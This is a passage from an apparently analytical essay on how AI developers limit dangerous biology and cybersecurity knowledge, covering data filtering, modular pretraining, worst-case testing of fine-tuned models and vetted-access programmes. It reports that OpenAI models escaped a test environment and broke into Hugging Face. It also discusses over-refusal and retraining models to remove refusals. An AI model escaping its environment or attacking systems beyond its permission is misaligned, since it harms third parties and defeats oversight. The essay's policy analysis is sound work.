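How much she loses depends partly on how cleanly the filter separates dangerous biology from the rest. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has a precision of 44% when it catches 98% of hazardous documents. At that rate, a filter that removes 980 of 1,000 hazardous documents also removes about 1,250 harmless ones. EleutherAI, the laboratory behind the classifier, sees this as good news in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, because the models kept most of their performance despite the removal of so much harmless text, and better filters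 should remove far less.

Filtering may well spare unrelated abilities, but O'Brien and colleagues' finding doesn't cover the abilities the virologist needs. The researchers measured harmless biology knowledge with high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. One WMDP-Bio question asks which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. This is everyday knowledge in gene therapy, yet the researchers count a model's ignorance of it as a success.

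Performance drops on related subjects too. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, every method that targeted medicine also made the models worse at biology. Filtering hurt the largest protein model most on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.34 for retroviral proteins, compared with an average of 0.12 for all viral proteins.

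A virologist whose model lacks the knowledge she needs can give it the papers she is working from, or have someone train it further on her field's literature. Developers worry that people seeking dangerous knowledge could use the same methods. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could give only trusted users access to a database of the withheld knowledge. Their test was too easy to show whether a few papers in a prompt can replace a broad grounding in virology, because the passage supplied to the model always contained the answer.

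Filtering may not be an option for the security analyst, because a model that had never read about exploits could hardly explain one to her. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a way round the choice between teaching everyone and teaching nobody. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the network and steers what the model learns from, say, virology papers mostly into one of them. A layer's output for an input x is then

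output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(x)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is present and 0 if it is not. In a model with 800 million parameters, the researchers made separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module left the model about as ignorant of its subject as if the data had never been there, and leaving it in kept the knowledge. One training run did the work of five separately filtered models. The pattern held up to 5 billion parameters, although the test of whether the knowledge would come back used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery from a bigger effort.

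Shilov and colleagues tested an earlier version of the idea and found that it also works better with imperfect labels, because a dangerous document that the filter misses still mostly changes the removable part of the model. This version slowed general training by 6%.

A developer could then publish the core and keep the virology module on its own servers for approved users. That would serve many virologists, but not those who have to keep their data in-house. They would need their own copy of the module, and anyone with a copy could pass it on.

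### Judging a release by its worst case

If users can remove the refusals, a developer learns little about the danger of a release by testing a model that still has them. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the released model scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused every one. A version that OpenAI had retrained to be as dangerous as possible beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

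Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They made one version for biology and another for cyberattack. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the biology version did slightly better than the hosted o3 on one test and worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, ran four more tests and found it about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1.

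OpenAI had already judged o3 to fall short of "High" capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came close to gpt-oss on most of the tests. The retraining hardly helped in cybersecurity. The released model had never refused those exercises, and every model failed the simulated network attacks unless it got hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add a little to the biological capabilities already public, and released it.

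OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data with filters from GPT-4o and also roughly halved several biology datasets. It had not cut the biology data for o4-mini, a hosted model. Yet when both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability and o4-mini's results would predict. A thin answer from gpt-oss about virology is therefore less likely to come from missing knowledge than the filtering alone would suggest. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the details of a filter matter, and complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

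The comparison with other open models errs in both directions. OpenAI retrained only its own model, so the comparison understated the worst that rival models could do and probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But OpenAI did not try adding back the documents filtered out of the training data, which Wallace and colleagues admit might have made the model more capable. They also warn against looking only at added risk.

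METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. OpenAI also limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, so METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and considers five of the urgent ones done. The recommendations led OpenAI to correct a test that had overstated performance and to train the model on data closer to the biology tasks where it was weakest.

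The sixth was to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss scored but not how close it came to a score that would have stopped the release. METR also describes a case outside the scope of its review, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

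Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling, a much larger model with 975 billion parameters, before publishing it in July 2026. Its own staff tested the model for dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, for ordinary misuse, and with harmful prompts in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations with early access also tested it: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattack, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. The company also tested versions of Inkling with the refusals suppressed, but the model card omits their scores and gives only the overall conclusion that Inkling adds no material risk.

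Thinking Machines Lab would like to separate dangerous abilities from general ones in stronger models, and it is funding outside research to help. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per project. It asks for research on how to filter hazardous data without discarding large amounts of benign science. It also lists a question more directly relevant to the security analyst. The company suspects that some skills, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, help defenders more than attackers, and it proposes training a model on those skills and then measuring how much each side gains.

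## Giving vetted users models with fewer restrictions

A provider that has checked who holds an account can treat an expert and a misuser differently even if they send the same words. In the earlier example, 190 experts and 10 misusers all send the same question. If the provider answers only vetted users, and 133 of the experts and one of the misusers have passed vetting, it wrongly refuses 30% of the experts and wrongly answers 10% of the misusers. These error rates add up to 40%, whereas no safeguard that relies on the text alone can get the sum below 100%.

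If a share a of the experts and a share b of the misusers pass the vetting, the sum is

(1 − a) + b = 1 − (a − b)

Vetting therefore helps whenever experts pass more often than misusers. Slow or narrow admission lowers a, while stolen accounts and convincing impostors raise b.

### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI and Anthropic both run vetting programmes for computer security on their hosted models. The details differ, but the process is roughly this:

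1. The applicant describes her work and proves who she is. Under the current rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows a physical photo ID issued by a government and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.
2. The company decides whether to admit the applicant, and to which tier. Higher tiers demand more evidence of professional work and tighter security.
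3. An administrator turns the access on for particular staff or projects. At OpenAI it stays off by default even after approval.
4. The provider relaxes its filters for those users or lets them use a more permissive model, and it monitors what they do.
5. If it sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw the access.

Some limits remain in every tier. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI forbids approved users from testing a system without its owner's permission.

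OpenAI's rule is hard to enforce because verifying an analyst's identity with a passport does not show whether a server's owner has agreed to her test. Anthropic asks in-house attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A team could lie, but Anthropic would know whom to hold responsible. In the student contest, the models could not check typed claims of authority, and such claims did not reduce refusals.

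### OpenAI's relaxed filters and permissive models

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning a break-in. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered these programmers.

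From the start of the programme, users who verified their identity would run into fewer blocks from OpenAI's filters, and a smaller, invited group could ask for models that were themselves more permissive. In April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for its highest tiers. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), this version of GPT-5.4 refused less and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. Willison (2026) noted that the basic check needed only a photo of an ID, but that anyone who wanted the best tools had to fill in a further application form.

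GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security task. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the models' responses to a request to try an exploit on a named live server. GPT-5.5 with relaxed filters offered to check for the flaw without exploiting it. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and showed that it worked on a local test service.

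In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main model, and Daybreak Red offered a new permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each arrangement responded to requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting round a login:

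| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters gained the user half a percentage point, because the model itself refused almost everything. This is the clearest evidence so far for Hartford's point that no outside layer can make a model answer what its developer trained it to refuse. A provider that wants to serve vetted users has to train another model, which takes time. OpenAI, for example, released the cyber version of GPT-5.6 a month after it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July.

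The result covers only requests near the limit of what OpenAI allows anyone. It does not show how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response, which OpenAI recommends it for, and a model can complete a request incorrectly. In OpenAI's skill tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding severe new ones. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. On ExploitBench, a harder exploitation test, Sol with Blue access did best within the standard 300 turns. Models that refused less did not always perform better, which was also true of the less-restricted derivatives that David and Gervais tested.

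GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, goes beyond permission. OpenAI reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Astra, a general model, on most security tasks even where Astra does not refuse. It is also the hardest to get. OpenAI's current rules assign access as follows:

| Models | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
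| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who passes the check still gets the ordinary safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models. A few individuals have Red, but nobody can apply for this exception.

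Even when the user is honest, a more permissive model acting as an agent may attack something the user never meant it to touch. OpenAI's models did this in July, when they escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident, to teach it to stay within the systems it has permission to test.

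### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began with two programmes in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. The Cyber Verification Program relaxed the filters on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals who applied. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the Cyber Verification Program was then free and had one level of access.

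On 2 September, Anthropic approved the company Fintable for that level. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) says that Claude will no longer block basic penetration testing (simulated attacks that test a system's defences), red teaming or bug-bounty work by default. The approval applied to one account, and the company had to apply separately for any other account it used.

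On 6 October Anthropic combined its programmes into three tiers. All three include the Mythos models, which until then only Glasswing members could use directly.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
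| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Defense Access covers most of the security analyst's work. A freelance penetration tester fares worse, because basic penetration testing, which September's single tier covered, now falls under Red Team Access, and only organisations can apply for that. Bug-bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for a reward, can still apply for Defense Access.

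A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year and must employ at least two testers with professional certificates, publish information about its services, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements are demanding, but a two-person company could meet them.

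Approved users still meet some refusals. Anthropic warns that both the models and the filters may block work that a user's tier allows, but says it is still trying to reduce these errors. The programme matters because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), although users can review their own code and patch known flaws without joining.

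### Results so far

The companies have published only rough figures on admissions. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Glasswing began with about 50 participants. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was adding firms in power, water, healthcare and communications.

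The evidence that these models find flaws is stronger than the evidence that vetting makes the world safer. According to CyberScoop, GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and produced exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and the owners have patched them all. Those results came from OpenAI's researchers, so they show what the model can do when experts use it, but not what outside users have done with it.

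One of those outside users is Jared Atkinson, the technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps. He told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks of occasional attempts, and that fewer needless refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI chose the testimonial, and the new model was more capable as well as less likely to refuse, so the drop in refusals may explain little of the time saved.

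claudenews (2026), in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, cites 129,000 verified findings from Glasswing's partners and points out that a verified flaw is not yet a repaired one. Anthropic itself is cautious about the effect. When Anthropic (2026) launched a broader security effort in October, it conceded that the partners' many discoveries had not yet reduced the risk enough.

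To judge how well the programmes remedy over-refusal, it would help to know how many legitimate applicants the companies reject, how long the others wait, and how often approved users still get blocked. The number of rejections matters most to people without access, and testimonials from admitted users don't show it.

### Biology

Anthropic's security programme doesn't help virologists, because every tier keeps the company's biology safeguards. OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as high-risk in biology, chemistry and computer security.

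OpenAI announced alongside GPT-5 in August 2025 that organisations working on biodefence or other life sciences could apply for a less restricted version of the model. The company would weigh the benefit of each project against the risk.

Vetting is harder to design for biology than for computer security. A bank can consent to an attack on its own systems, and a provider can ask for proof of that consent, but no one's permission makes a recipe for a pandemic virus safe to share. Misuse by one approved person could also do far more damage in biology, so b in the formula above has to be very small.

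In biology, a provider could use official records to vet users. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff undergo security checks. A provider that relied on those records would get trustworthy applicants, but it would exclude researchers who design proteins on a computer and never handle a pathogen. Several hosted models refused this kind of user in the tests by Weidener and colleagues.

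### Who gets left out

The security of widely used software often depends on volunteers. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford compliance, while the maintainers of the open-source code their products rely on face automated attacks without the same tools.

The providers have responded partly by admitting individuals. Anthropic says independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, which includes its Mythos models. Applicants need a paid plan but not an employer. OpenAI's response is weaker because its individual tier doesn't reduce refusals on the newest models.

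Anthropic and OpenAI also offer help that requires no direct access. Anthropic gives open-source projects free scans from its strongest models, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help such projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders in general. Scans will find flaws for maintainers but won't let them investigate their own suspicions.

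Students may have trouble qualifying as individuals. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be 18 or over, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ask about the applicant's security work, which a beginner may not have done yet. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, which would probably suit a team like those in the cyber-defence contest better than separate applications.

Nationality and location can matter too. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some vetted American organisations until October. Anthropic had admitted bodies outside the United States to the older Mythos Preview, reportedly including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It now considers the law where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is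 also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, but they can count against honest researchers because of a country's laws, which they cannot change.

### Waiting for approval during an attack

Approval can be fast. Claude blocked a request from a researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) in the morning, and Anthropic accepted the researcher into its programme that afternoon. But even the two-day target would be too slow for a company with an intruder on its network. The responders at Hugging Face needed answers within hours and turned to an open-weight model.

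Applying before access is needed works for a bank with a security department. A small hospital is more likely to call in an outside firm, and then it depends on that firm having approval. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only work on the user's own systems. A firm that serves clients needs a second approval for each service it offers, with a target turnaround of about a week. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from using it for customers and sends firms that serve clients to a separate partner programme.

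Seat limits could also cause trouble. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds the seat limit of its Red Team or Specialized tier, every workspace loses the relaxed safeguards until the organisation is back under the limit. A team that hurriedly added colleagues during an incident could lose that access. Providers could reduce these risks with a temporary emergency tier that expires after a few days and gets a full review afterwards, though attackers would try to use it.

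### Logs, stolen accounts and insiders

Vetting works partly because the provider can watch what approved users do. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes users accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. A security analyst may therefore have to send an employer's unpatched flaws or stolen passwords to a company that keeps a copy.

Anthropic requires data retention by default, except for organisations already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the retained data in cloud storage that they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. Customers who have zero retention can use GPT-6 Cyber only if they set up a special safety-processing arrangement.

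Users also worry about how their records will be used. In October, OpenAI told members that it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The suspicion was reasonable, since the original message had described a broader use of the data.

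A thief who takes over an approved account gains its privileges. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026, and it accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. Anthropic lets Defense Access users keep software keys that expire within seven days, but from 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant logins instead. Until then, a thief who steals a new key could use it for up to a week if nobody notices.

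These measures do little against a dishonest employee whose job gives him a plausible reason for every request. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers, but the organisation itself attests to having done them. Monitoring may reveal an unusual pattern of work but is unlikely to catch one stolen exploit among a hundred legitimate ones.

Anthropic's scanning products avoid some of the problem. A customer of Claude Security submits its own code, and Mythos 5 searches it and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The user never prompts the model, so neither a thief nor an insider can directly ask it for an attack. The list is still useful to an attacker until someone fixes the flaws, and experts cannot ask follow-up questions.

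### Companies as judges of expertise

By June 2026, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that the two companies helped to decide which defenders could use the most advanced tools, and earned money from those they admitted. A security firm without access could lose business to a rival that had it.

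OpenAI had anticipated the objection in April. It wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves, and promised clear, objective criteria that it would automate over time. An identity check meets those criteria better than OpenAI's current rules do, because the company also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which is a matter of opinion.

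Anthropic publishes more detailed criteria, including which certificates count, but it keeps the final decision. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic judges the new application too. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation together with the US government, which is a public authority but not one that a foreign applicant would regard as neutral.

Someone has to decide who gets access, and a government licence for security researchers could easily be slower and more political than a company's application form. A professional body might do better, since accreditation schemes for penetration testers already exist and Anthropic accepts them as evidence. Outside review of rejected applications would also help, and it would show how many honest applicants the vetting turns away, a figure that is currently missing.

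### Vetting people who download a model

The provider of a hosted service can keep vetting users after admitting them, because it can monitor their accounts and close them. With a downloadable model, the provider can vet users only before the download. Afterwards it has a name and perhaps a signed licence, but no control over the file.

Developers have tried three arrangements that come close to vetted access:

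| | Gated download | Hosted fine-tuning | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | The developer approves each person before the download | The customer adapts a model that stays on the provider's servers | The developer starts with limited access or weaker versions and publishes more later |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | No | Yes | Only until it publishes the weights |
| Can the user keep data in-house? | Yes | No | Only after publication |
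| Example | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, since 2021 | OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 |

Meta offered the first LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied, and it considered each application separately. Within about two weeks someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them. Careful selection makes such a leak less likely, but the risk grows with every person admitted. If each of n recipients independently has a chance p of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

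P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 25 recipients and 87% with 200, about the number of organisations that had Mythos Preview in June. A single leak is enough to make the weights public for good, whereas a dishonest user of a hosted model can do harm only until the provider notices.

How much a leak matters depends on what the gated version adds. If a developer has already published a model with trained refusals, and gives vetted users a copy that differs only in refusing less, a leak would add little risk, because third parties can already make such copies. The gated copy would still be useful to the bank's security team, because the team may not be allowed to run an altered model from a stranger but could accept one from the original developer. Gating makes much less sense for a model with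 new dangerous abilities, such as GPT-6 Cyber, because a leak would give attackers abilities they lacked.

Hosted fine-tuning suits an expert who wants a model adapted to her field and doesn't mind where it runs. The provider can screen the training data, as OpenAI does, and keep its filters on the adapted model. It can also delete the model. But the customer has to upload her documents, so hosted fine-tuning doesn't suit someone who chose open weights for privacy.

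OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to generate deceptive text. It published the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then outsiders had already released a replica, so the delay kept a comparable model from the public for less time than OpenAI had planned.

Competition limits today's programmes in the same way. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced AI before the same offensive abilities become widely available. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access in February, it already expected other developers to release capable open-weight models soon. Once such a model is public, vetting no longer keeps these abilities from attackers, so the delay is useful only if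 defenders have used it to repair their systems. An analyst who cannot send data to a provider benefits from the delay only when other people find and fix flaws.
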